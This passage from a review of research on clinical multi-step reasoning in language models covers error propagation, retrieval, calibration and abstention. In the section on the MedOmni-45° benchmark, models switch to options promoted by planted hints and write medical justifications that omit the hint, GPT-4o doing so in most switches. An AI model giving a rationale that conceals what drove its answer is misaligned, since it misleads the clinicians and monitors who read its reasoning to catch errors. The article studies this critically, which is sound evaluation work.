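3. It receives later findings that are relevant to its list and its tests, then gives a final diagnosis and a treatment plan.

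An early mistake can affect the outcome in two ways here. The model may stick to a wrong suspicion, or it may fail to order a test and so never see the result. To measure the effect of such mistakes, Cao and Chen replaced the model's lists and test orders with those of specialists, first at stage 1 only, then at stages 1 and 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the text-only versions of selected models.

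| Model | Model's own answers throughout | Specialists' answers at stage 1 | Specialists' answers at stages 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 44 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 36 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 35 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 33 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 61 | 82 |

Correcting stage 1 alone raised accuracy by five to seven points for every model in the study. If mistakes at that stage caused most of the loss in accuracy, the gain should have been much larger.

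The big improvement came only with the specialists' answers at stage 2, and it is hard to interpret. The specialists wrote their updated lists after seeing test results, so the lists probably contain the right diagnosis and few others, and a model might do well just by choosing from them. The specialists' test orders also give the model later findings that it might otherwise have missed. GPT-5.5's jump from 36% to 88% therefore reflects strong hints and extra evidence as well as the removal of its own mistakes.

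Another problem is that Cao and Chen don't define their accuracy figures. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, beat GPT-5.5 by 26 points when both worked from their own answers. It also beat two larger versions of Qwen2.5. The measure may penalise models for naming many possible diagnoses, in which case it would be a poor guide to how often they find the right one.

The paper's main experiment provides better evidence that errors carry over from one stage to the next. After stages 1 and 2, a checking system compares the model's list of diagnoses and its test orders with disease profiles drawn mostly from clinical guidelines. It can remove a diagnosis the evidence contradicts, add one the model overlooked, or order a missing test. Unlike the specialists' lists, these corrections don't depend on anyone knowing the answer.

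With the checks, GPT-5.5's score for its final diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.71 out of 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.10. Checking only the list of diagnoses raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.64, and checking only the tests raised it to 0.63, so wrong suspicions and missing tests both seem to matter. The system also passes its corrections to the final stage as hints, which may account for part of the gain. Overall, mistakes in the early stages seem to lower these models' final-diagnosis scores by up to about 0.1.

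### ClinicalMC and MedChain: from admission to treatment

*ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows patients through several "courses" of an illness, from admission to discharge, each with its own complaint, tests, assessment and treatment. The models produced worse treatment plans in later courses than in the first. For example, the overlap between Llama-3.3-70B's plans and the reference plans fell from 10.9% to 5.7% on the English cases and from 6.4% to 2.0% on the Chinese ones.

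Errors carried over from earlier stages can't be the cause, because the models were given the correct answers for those stages. Hou and colleagues blame the growing length and repetitiveness of the records. The reference plans may also contribute. The team had GPT-4o write the initial treatment plans because the source records lacked them, but took the later plans from the records. A language model's plan may be more likely to match one written by GPT-4o than one written by the patient's doctors.

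In a separate run on a sample of about 100 cases per language, Hou and colleagues gave the models their own earlier answers. Average scores fell by 9 to 14 points for the three models tested on the English cases, but rose by 1 to 4 points for three models on the Chinese cases. The team attributes the difference to the Chinese cases being shorter, so that earlier answers serve as useful context and errors have less time to accumulate.

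The scoring rule is another possible explanation. Once a model made an error, the team marked all its later tasks in that case as invalid. If invalid tasks score zero, the rule itself lowers the scores on later tasks, whatever the model would have answered. If invalid tasks are left out of the average, the remaining cases are mostly ones that are easy for the model, so its score can rise. Either way, the result doesn't show whether an earlier error made the model's later answers worse.

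As in ASCENT, accuracy on the first step also differs between runs. The first task in each case is to choose a hospital department, and no earlier answer can affect it, but accuracy on the English cases was 6 to 13 points lower in the run that used the models' own answers. The sample may have contained harder cases than the full set. The models are also small or old, with GPT-4o-mini among the best known.

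In *MedChain*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler comparison on Chinese cases with five stages, the last two being diagnosis and treatment. GPT-4o-mini's diagnosis score rose from 0.416 to 0.452 when it received the correct result of the previous stage instead of its own. Its treatment score rose from 0.393 to 0.442 when it received the correct diagnosis. Across five systems, the change in diagnosis score ranged from −0.01 to +0.05.

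Four of the five systems also gained between 0.01 and 0.08 on treatment. The fifth, an open model called InternVL2, appears to have dropped from 0.447 to 0.290, but the paper's main results give 0.290 as its score with its own earlier answers, so one of the figures is probably a mistake. These effects are small, but the systems scored below 0.5 even with correct inputs, and a wrong diagnosis lowers a model's score less if the model often picks the wrong treatment for the right diagnosis anyway.

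### How often do models recover from a wrong start?

Some models often recover from earlier errors. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the final treatment plan, and the models had to request information one item at a time.

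The first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right in 323 of the 630 completed attempts. The model reached a fully correct diagnosis by the third round in 34.4% of these. When the first diagnosis was right, the third was also right 49.2% of the time. The success rate was therefore about 15 points lower after a wrong or partly right start, but part of that difference must come from cases that are hard in every round. Braitsch and colleagues write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of right ones, but by their own figures the rates were 65.6% and 49.2%.

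Even these figures make the models look worse than they were, because each round requires a more specific diagnosis. Most of the models whose scores fell still named the right disease but left out a subtype or risk category. In one leukaemia case, 26 of the 29 diagnoses that were correct in the first round no longer earned full marks by the third, mainly for this reason. The missing detail matters in blood cancer, where treatment depends on the subtype, but leaving it out is a different error from sticking with the wrong disease.

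Models differed widely in how often they corrected a wrong first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 together corrected 13 of 14, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, and nobody substituted correct first diagnoses to see what would change, but they are enough to show that a strong model can recover from a wrong first diagnosis.

A wrong diagnosis can also persist because the model never gets the evidence that would correct it. In Ling (2026), *From Hindsight to Foresight*, GPT-5.5 worked through 181 cases by requesting evidence step by step. After each request, a fresh copy of the model read the evidence so far and made a diagnosis without relying on the previous diagnosis. Even so, 90.8% of the steps that began with a wrong diagnosis ended with one. Researchers who looked only at this persistence might think the model was sticking to its earlier answers.

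GPT-5.5's accuracy depended heavily on which facts it had. After three requests, it was right in 33.1% of cases. Ling then let the model see each complete case, without the answer, and pick the most useful facts. With three of those facts, it was right in 73.5%. Only 58.7% of its original requests had produced a fact that it didn't already have.

Stopping too early has a similar effect. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examined cases in which nine models had submitted a diagnosis before they had enough evidence. When the researchers supplied the missing evidence without showing the models their original diagnoses, the models' top choice was right 20 to 33 percentage points more often. The models could have used this evidence, but they stopped before seeing it. For the patient, one mistake still leads to another, but telling the model to doubt its first diagnosis would help only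 if it then requested the right test.

### Tests on current models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of ASCENT's rollout on a model newer than o3-mini, which dates from early 2025. VeriDx covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no comparable results seem to exist for their successors, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The recovery rates of the two Claude models suggest that newer systems may carry fewer mistakes forward, but 14 initial errors are too few for a firm estimate.

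Researchers could test for error propagation with little effort by using the 156 linked cases from the Chinese licensing exam. Cha and colleagues have already run them with each question in a separate conversation, and they suggest keeping the conversation history in future work. A researcher could give a current model the questions about each patient both ways. Accuracy on the first question should be the same in both runs. If accuracy on the later questions fell when the model could see its own earlier answers, and fell mainly after wrong ones, that would be good evidence of propagation. Neither run would need to show the model a correct answer, so hints would not confuse the result.

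## Why do chains break, and do longer reasoning and retrieval repair them?

Suppose a model prescribes clarithromycin instead of erythromycin for the pregnant woman with pneumonia. It may never have learned which drug doctors prefer in pregnancy, or it may have learned this but failed to apply it to her. It may also have taken a shortcut and named a drug that often appears near "penicillin allergy" in medical writing.

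Each cause of a broken chain calls for a different remedy. Retrieval can supply a missing fact, and writing out intermediate steps may help a model combine facts it already has. Neither reliably prevents shortcuts, since a model can write plausible steps towards an answer it reached by association. Three tests help to distinguish the causes.

| Cause | Ask about each fact separately | Add the facts to the input | Add irrelevant details |
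|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | At least one answer is wrong | The answer becomes right | Little changes |
| Facts not joined | All answers are right | The answer stays wrong | Little changes |
| Shortcut | Answers may be right or wrong | The answer may stay wrong | The answer may change |

Few studies run even one of these tests without a confound. The recovery rate in ShatterMed-QA comes from the second test, but the added passage contained the answer marked correct as well as the missing fact.

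### Knowing a rule without applying it

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, ran a version of the first test. Each item pairs a short premise with a statement. The model has to decide whether the premise entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The items fall into four families:

- **Causal attribution.** In a trial with no comparison group, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with a silver cream. The statement is that the cream speeds up healing.
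- **Compositional grounding.** A woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The statement is that she can expect better blood sugar, a healthier heart and protected kidneys.
- **Epistemic verification.** A woman has fever, pain in her side, painful urination and *E. coli* in her urine, but her doctor blames a pulled muscle. The statement is that she has a urinary infection.
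- **Risk state abstraction.** Of 70 patients in a trial, 20 had pain at the injection site and 3 had a heart attack. The statement is that injection-site pain was the greatest risk.

For each item, the team also wrote two true-or-false probes of the relevant knowledge. The probes for the metformin case were the statements that the dose is unsafe because of the patient's kidneys and that it is acceptable. Six models answered every item and probe ten times, both directly and with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage accuracy with step-by-step reasoning.

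| Family | Probes, average | Main task, average | Main task, o3 | Main task, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 93.7 | 52.0 | 72 | 29 |
| Compositional grounding | 95.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 10 |
| Epistemic verification | 95.3 | 23.5 | 17 | 27 |
| Risk state abstraction | 84.7 | 9.5 | 0 | 27 |

The models averaged 0.918 on the probes across both prompts. For the main task, the abstract gives 0.25, but the detailed results average 0.21. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it.

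The gap is too large to be a believable measure of reasoning. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so a model that scores zero must be consistently choosing a label that is wrong according to the answer key. In the metformin case the key's label is "contradiction", which by the paper's definition means that the statement cannot be true if the premise is. But metformin can lower blood sugar even in a patient who shouldn't take it, so "neutral" is at least as defensible. The key is also inconsistent, because the template for causal items labels them "contradiction" while the discussion of the wound cream treats "neutral" as correct. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model and the weakest on the probes, beat o3 in three of the four families with scores no better than guessing.

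The probes are also easier in ways unrelated to knowledge. A guess is right half the time, and the metformin probe already states the link between the dose and the kidneys, so the model only has to agree with it. The probe prompt also tells the model to use established medical knowledge, whereas the main prompt just asks how two texts are related.

Some of the published answers do show a model failing to use what it knows. In the urinary infection case, a model called the diagnosis reasonable on the objective evidence, then rejected it because the doctor disagreed. In the trial case, a model picked injection-site pain as the greatest risk because it was the most common. The labels for these items are sound, and the models usually got the matching probes right. But ten items in each family are too few to show how common such failures are, and the paper calls its conclusions indicative. The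 newest models it tested, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the results don't cover the current generation.

### Irrelevant sentences and shortcuts

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the third test in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*. They removed the answer options from 512 MedQA cases and inserted ten medically irrelevant sentences at random points in each. A clinician checked 51 of the cases and agreed that none of the additions should affect the diagnosis.

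Adding irrelevant sentences lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 38.9% to 29.5%, the largest drop among nine models. Even a single irrelevant sentence lowered it by 3.5 points. When blank space of the same length replaced the added sentences, accuracy was 39.0%, so the drop came from the sentences' content and not the extra length. Larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, lost little accuracy.

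A model that matches words in the story to diagnoses would behave like Llama 3.1 8B, but a model that tries to reason and can't pick out the relevant findings would too. Doctors might also make mistakes, though none took the test. A more informative experiment would change a detail that matters. If a model still avoids amoxicillin after researchers remove the penicillin allergy from the woman's story, it probably wasn't using the allergy.

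Missing facts look like the most common cause of broken chains in small models. Fan and colleagues found this pattern in one small model on exam questions. The evidence is thinner for the strongest models, but GPT-5.1's shortfall on multi-hop graph queries was small, which suggests that any separate problem with joining facts is also small.

### What the theorems prove

Some researchers think models fail to combine facts because of the transformer design. In each layer of a transformer, components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, but they can carry only a limited amount.

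Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, worked out what this means for a single layer. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of *n* people, then lists each mother's job, and finally asks for the job of John's mother. Answering requires composing two functions, "mother of" and "job of". A single layer cannot do this reliably if

*H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n*

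Here *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the number of values each head outputs, and *p* the number of bits per value. The left side is the most information the layer can carry from the list of jobs to the place where it must answer. The right side is the information in the whole list. The layer would need the whole list because it works in one pass, so it can't first identify John's mother as Helen and then fetch only her job. If the list doesn't fit, the layer will get some questions wrong.

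For a layer with 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, the left side is about 66,000 bits. The theorem then applies only if each list has more than about 5,300 entries. With 10,000 entries, it guarantees an error rate of at least 17%, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

Writing down an intermediate step avoids the problem. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", it can read the name back and look up Helen's job. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add. If standard conjectures in computer science hold, a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve every problem of certain sequential kinds, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. What it gains depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input:

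- If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the length, they add little.
- If they grow in proportion to the length, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads symbols one by one and keeps track of which of a fixed set of states it is in.
- If they grow as a polynomial (the square or cube of the length, for example), it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

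A transformer with no limit on the number of steps can carry out any computation that a computer can, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

These results don't establish what deployed models can do, mainly because those models have dozens of layers, so one layer can find Helen and the next can look up her job. Peng and colleagues say that their argument doesn't hold for multiple layers. They also give a result for any number of layers, but it depends on an unproven conjecture and applies only to large enough problems with long chains.

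Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, later proved, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that a model with L layers has trouble composing L functions in sequence. But they showed that one more layer makes the task easy, and their limit applies only to enormous inputs. For two layers of the size in the example above, the prompt's length would have to be a number with more than 1,200 digits.

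The theorems on composition also concern facts listed in the prompt, while most medical benchmarks test facts the model learned in training. The positive results show only that some setting of a model's internal numbers would solve a problem, not that training will find it. A two-fact clinical question is well within a current model's theoretical limits, so a failure on one needs another explanation. The theorems don't explain why extended thinking failed to help in Basu's study either, since they suggest written steps should make chains easier.

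### Asking for steps on clinical text

Asking a model to reason step by step can lower its accuracy. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, gave 95 models 87 tasks based on patient records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model did every task twice, once with a prompt that asked for only the answer and once with a prompt that asked it to work step by step first. With the step-by-step prompt, 82 models scored lower, and none of the other 13 gained more than 2.2 points.

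| Model | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode on | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 33.9 | 33.3 |

The result probably holds for these tasks, but it is weak evidence about multi-step reasoning. Many of the tasks involve finding names in a note, assigning a code or sorting a text into a category, which may not require combining facts. For summaries and written answers, the score measures word overlap with a reference, so a good answer in different words scores lower. Some models may also have failed to give a usable final answer after their reasoning. The team limited one analysis to models that gave valid answers more than 90% of the time when reasoning in steps, which implies that others fell short of that rate.

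The Qwen3-8B results suggest a different conclusion from the paper's title. Turning on the model's trained thinking mode raised its score by six points, while asking for steps with that mode off lowered it slightly. Training a model to reason evidently has a different effect from telling it to reason. The instruction may also be redundant for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which already reason before answering.

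Wu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered scores more when the reasoning was longer. They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by reasoning length and compared scores on the same items with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5 points for the shortest reasoning to 15 for the longest. Wu and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over longer chains. That is plausible, but a model may also write more when it is already confused, in which case the extra length would not be causing the errors.

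They also had o3 check the models' written reasoning on three harder tasks, two on diagnosis and one on predicting death in hospital. It flagged unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample noticed that models sometimes treated a past illness as a current one. Extra reasoning steps about a patient's record can therefore introduce false facts as well as connect true ones.

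### Reasoning models and teams of agents

Another approach is to have several copies of a model discuss a case. In MedAgents, the copies play different specialists and try to agree on an answer. MDAgents adjusts the size and form of the team to the difficulty of the question. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared such systems with reasoning models on 862 questions from eight medical question sets, all of which fewer than half of its test models had answered correctly. Medical students rated a sample and found that the hard questions needed more reasoning steps than those in the original sets.

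The table gives average accuracy in per cent. GPT-4o is an ordinary model, while o1-mini and o3-mini are reasoning models. "Multi-Persona" is a prompt that has one model argue from several points of view.

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 26.2 | 28.2 | 33.0 |
| Multi-Persona | 27.9 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| MedAgents | 25.9 | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| MDAgents | 24.2 | 26.0 | 35.2 |

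Shao and colleagues conclude that agents and trained reasoning each help and that their benefits add together. They base this mainly on a comparison with models given no special prompt. O3-mini, for instance, scored 27.8% alone and about 35% with MDAgents. But the team appears to have selected the hard questions using those same unprompted runs. Questions that a model missed partly through bad luck were more likely to enter the set, which lowers the unprompted score and would make a second attempt by any method look like an improvement.

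Comparing the methods with each other is fairer, since none of them was used to choose the questions. The two agent teams, MDAgents and MedAgents, add very little in this comparison. With GPT-4o, both did slightly worse than a simple prompt to reason step by step. With o3-mini, MDAgents scored 2.2 points higher than that prompt, and MedAgents scored 0.6 lower. AFlow, which searches automatically for a good sequence of prompts, did better with GPT-4o, at 29.8%, but it wasn't run on the reasoning models.

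The choice of model made a bigger difference. With the same step-by-step prompt, o3-mini scored almost seven points higher than GPT-4o. With no special prompt, o3-mini roughly matched GPT-4o with agents, at about a tenth of the cost per question or less. Reasoning training may explain the gains, although the two models differ in other ways too. Accuracy rose more on the part of MedXpertQA labelled as reasoning (from 14.3% to 28.0%) than on the part labelled as understanding (from 14.0% to 22.7%), which fits that explanation. However, each part has only 100 questions, so the difference between the two gains is uncertain.

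These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the best of them still missed about two-thirds of the questions. Their error rate on ordinary cases can't be inferred from that figure, because the researchers chose questions that models tend to miss. Stronger models might leave even less for a team of agents to correct, or they might make better use of the discussion.

### Why retrieval helps so much in some tests

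Retrieval supplies facts, but the model still has to join them, so retrieval helps more when the model lacks facts than when it joins them badly. Suppose a model knows each fact in a two-fact question 60% of the time and joins them correctly 95% of the time. It will answer about 34% of such questions correctly (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95). If retrieval raises its chance of having each fact to 95%, its score rises to 86%. A model that already knows 95% of the facts but joins them correctly only 70% of the time starts at 63%, and even perfect retrieval can't raise its score above 70%.

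This explains much of the difference between the published results. MedHopQA asks about rare diseases, and systems with access to documents scored roughly 20 to 25 points higher than GPT-4o answering from memory. In Basu's study, by contrast, five short passages helped much more with one-hop questions than with four-hop ones.

*Beyond Reachability* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured finding and joining separately on BioHopR's questions from PrimeKG. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a correct first answer with each method.

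| Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| From memory | 22.1% |
| Ordinary document retrieval | 40.3% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 46.8% |
| Retrieval from a graph (GraphRAG) | 54.8% |
| Ling and colleagues' system | 77.2% |

On BioHopR, asking the model to reason step by step more than doubled its accuracy and helped more than ordinary retrieval did. Such reasoning should help there because the questions are built from linked facts, unlike many of the reading tasks Wu and colleagues used.

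Ling and colleagues' system first predicts which kinds of link a question requires, such as drug to protein and then protein to disease. It then searches the graph for matching paths and scores the answers at the end of them. It found at least one correct answer for 94.8% of the questions but ranked a correct answer first for only 77.2%. In most of its failures, therefore, the system had found a correct answer but ranked a wrong one above it.

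Even a correct answer could rest on the wrong facts, and a clinician who checked only the final answer would miss this. One question was which diseases are associated with the proteins that imatinib, a cancer drug, acts on. One path runs from imatinib through the protein ABL1 to chronic myeloid leukaemia, which answers the question. Another reaches the same disease through a contraindication, a reason not to give a drug, and so doesn't support the answer. The system gave a correct answer with a valid path for 60.2% of the questions, and about 22% of its correct answers had invalid support.

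In a further experiment, better search alone raised accuracy from 63.9% to 69.2%, better scoring alone raised it to 70.1%, and both together raised it to 76.6%. Finding facts and choosing among them mattered about equally. However, the test favors graph search because its answer key comes from the same graph that the system searches.

Retrieval works less well when the source has gaps. *ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) splits a question into up to three smaller ones and restricts each to a small, relevant region of the knowledge graph PrimeKG. Its average accuracy was 54.2% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 46.2% for KGARevion, an earlier system that uses the same graph and the same small model. On short answers, the averages were 36.0% and 31.5%. But on short answers to PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, ReGraM scored 44.7% and KGARevion 53.5%. Lee and colleagues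 attribute the lower score to the graph's thin coverage of those questions. By their measure, PrimeKG covers 68% of what drug questions need but only 16% of what questions about diseases and symptoms need.

Multi-step questions are also difficult because the right search terms may depend on an earlier step. A search for the pregnant woman's fever and green phlegm may return pages on pneumonia, but the model has to settle on that diagnosis before it will look for a pneumonia guideline. If it decides she has a cold, it will search for cold treatments and find accurate advice for the wrong illness. Better systems search again after each step, but each search then relies on the reasoning before it.

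Retrieving textbook facts will probably help the strongest current models less than it helped Llama-3.1-8B, because they can already produce most of those facts without it. Retrieval is still necessary for facts that training can't supply, such as a patient's allergy or a guideline published last month.

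## Can a model tell when its reasoning has failed?

Some models can tell when their reasoning has failed, to a useful degree, but others of similar accuracy are much worse at it. This difference matters most in unsupervised use, where a clinician sees only the cases the system hands over, so an error it doesn't flag reaches the patient without review.

### Why a less accurate system can be safer

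Suppose a system gets 90% of 1,000 cases right, which leaves 100 wrong answers. The harm depends on how many of those 100 cases it hands over to a clinician. The table compares four invented systems and assumes that the clinician gets every case right.

| System | Cases sent to a clinician | Errors caught | Wrong answers that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, flags most of its errors | 200 | 80 | 20 |
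| 90% accurate, flags few of its errors | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% accurate, flags cases at random | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| 95% accurate, never hands over | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The system in the first row makes twice as many mistakes as the one in the last row, but fewer than half as many reach patients. Clinicians have to review 200 cases to achieve this, 120 of which the system had answered correctly. Judging a system requires both the number of errors that reach patients and the number of cases clinicians review, since a system that handed over every case would let no errors through but save no work.

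The assumption about the clinician is generous. If clinicians got 10% of the 200 cases wrong, another 20 patients would be affected, doubling the total. Handing cases over may also do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical image models, cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who knew that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians without a model.

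### Calibration and selective answering

A system needs a measure of confidence to decide which cases to hand over. Developers can ask the model to state its confidence in words ("80% sure"), read off the probability it assigns to each possible answer, or run it several times and see how often it gives the same answer.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Selective answering means acting only on answers whose confidence reaches a chosen cut-off. Two numbers describe the result:

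*Coverage = answers kept ÷ all answers*

*Selective error rate = wrong answers kept ÷ answers kept*

Good calibration alone doesn't make selective answering work. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found a similar problem in models that answer questions about medical images. The methods it used for comparison gave confidence scores that clustered around the model's overall accuracy, and the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped.

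Researchers therefore also measure whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Confidence on MedQA in October 2026

In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 "decision models" on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. A decision model returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901, so all 13 could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

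The table applies a cut-off of 0.90 to five of the models, as if every answer below it went to a clinician.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Questions handed over | Errors caught | Error rate among answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 88.3% | 396 | 134 of 149 | 1.7% |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2% | 231 | 111 of 188 | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 256 | 111 of 221 | 10.8% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 521 | 249 of 345 | 12.8% |
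| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 1,074 | 405 of 411 | 3.0% |

JEV and Solar Decide are less than six percentage points apart in accuracy, but among the answers kept above the cut-off, Solar Decide's error rate is more than six times JEV's. Both models gave these answers an average probability of about 98%, but JEV was right 98.3% of the time and Solar Decide 89.2%. A hospital that compared only the probabilities would think the two equally safe. Kev 4B was the least accurate model in the study, but it kept only 199 answers, so few of those were wrong.

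The study also tested ordinary language models, and the best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 40 questions wrong. If a perfect clinician answered the 396 questions JEV was unsure about, JEV's total would be 15 errors. That comparison favours JEV, since GPT-6.1 Sol gets no help from the clinician. If the clinician reviewed 396 of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers at random, about 28 errors would still remain. GPT-6.1 Sol might do better than either figure if the clinician reviewed its least confident answers instead, but Freyer and colleagues asked the ordinary models only for an answer letter, so they have no confidence figures for them.

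A fixed cut-off can also treat the same patient differently from one run to the next. Freyer and colleagues give the example of an answer that gets a probability of 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next, so the patient would see a clinician in one case but not the other. JEV gave exactly the same probability in all three runs for only 45% of the questions, although the average change was small (about 0.015).

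These figures probably make the models look better than they are, because the models may be confident about some questions only because those questions were in their training data. Each question also gives enough information to choose an answer, whereas a real patient's findings may be inconclusive.

### When models should abstain and don't

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer medical multiple-choice questions when they are uncertain. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little, but adding an explicit option to abstain helped consistently. This change is easy to make, and its effect suggests that some overconfidence comes from a format that requires an answer.

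Evidence from medical images is less encouraging. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which examines stated confidence on brain scans, cites audits in which models' average confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. Accepting every answer with confidence above 0.90 would therefore let through many wrong ones. Calibration training can help. After the training in *Just how sure are you?*, Google's medical model, MedGemma, recommended an answer in about 74 of every 100 cases on one set of images, and about 71 of those recommendations were right.

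Abstention can harm some patients even when a model's overall calibration error looks small. *OmniMed-Jev* cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which this happened to patients with under-represented conditions. One possible cause is that a model could be overconfident about a rare disease and too cautious about common ones. The cut-off would then send easy cases to the clinician and let the rare-disease errors through.

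### Does the written reasoning reveal the cause of an answer?

A second safeguard would be for a person or another program to read the model's reasoning and stop any case in which the reasoning looks wrong. This works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. *MedOmni-45°*, a benchmark by Ji, Guo and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference, tested this by planting hints.

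The benchmark has 1,804 multiple-choice questions, of which 500 come from MedMCQA. The team used a language model to generate the rest from textbooks and licensing exams, and annotators checked them. Seven models each answered every question once without a hint and 14 times with one. The team used seven kinds of hint, each to promote two different options. For example, they might tell the model that the user favours option B, cite an unreliable source, highlight an option or claim that the model had chosen it earlier. Thapa and colleagues instead planted a misleading statement in the model's own answer.

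The benchmark counts a switch when a model picks the hinted option after choosing a different one without the hint. It then asks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint:

*Faithfulness = switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches*

(The formula printed in the paper divides by all hinted questions instead. That can't be how the team calculated the scores, because a model with a faithfulness of 84% would then have to switch on at least 84% of hinted questions, and the model with that score resisted hints better than average.)

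QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, had a faithfulness score of up to 84%. GPT-4o scored about 20% to 30%, so in most of its switches it gave a medical argument for the new answer and did not mention the hint. OpenAI's o4-mini often showed no reasoning, and the team excluded it from this measure. Both OpenAI models switched answers about ten percentage points less often than the open models.

GPT-4o's score may be too low. The models ran at a setting that adds some randomness to their answers, so a model could switch to the hinted option by chance. Reasoning that left out the hint would then be accurate. These chance switches make up a larger share of all switches for a model that rarely follows hints, such as GPT-4o. They could also explain why faithfulness averaged below 10% for hints about the model's earlier answer, since those hints seldom changed its answer. Running each question several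 times without a hint would show how many switches to expect by chance.

Ji and colleagues combine faithfulness and resistance to hints into a safety score and plot it against accuracy. A model on the 45° line has equal safety and accuracy scores. QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81°, and they describe a universal trade-off between safety and performance. The evidence for this trade-off is thin, because the correlation is −0.53 across seven models whose accuracies all lie between 78.2% and 82.8%, and chance could easily produce one that size. A model can also get closer to 45° by being less accurate, and QwQ-32B was the least accurate of the seven.

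A model can give a plausible medical argument for an answer it chose for another reason, and someone who reads only the reasoning would miss this. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may disclose hints more or less often. Even a high score would not show that the stated reasoning is accurate, because a model can mention a hint and still misstate the rest of what led to its answer.

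### How often current models guess

Tests of general knowledge do cover the newest models. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions in six areas, including health. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all wrong, partial and missing answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The test's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

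These rates don't give the share of all answers that are wrong, because that also depends on how many questions a model answers correctly. For some models, the share can be calculated from the test's net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but Carbon gave less than a quarter as many wrong ones, much like the first system in the invented example.

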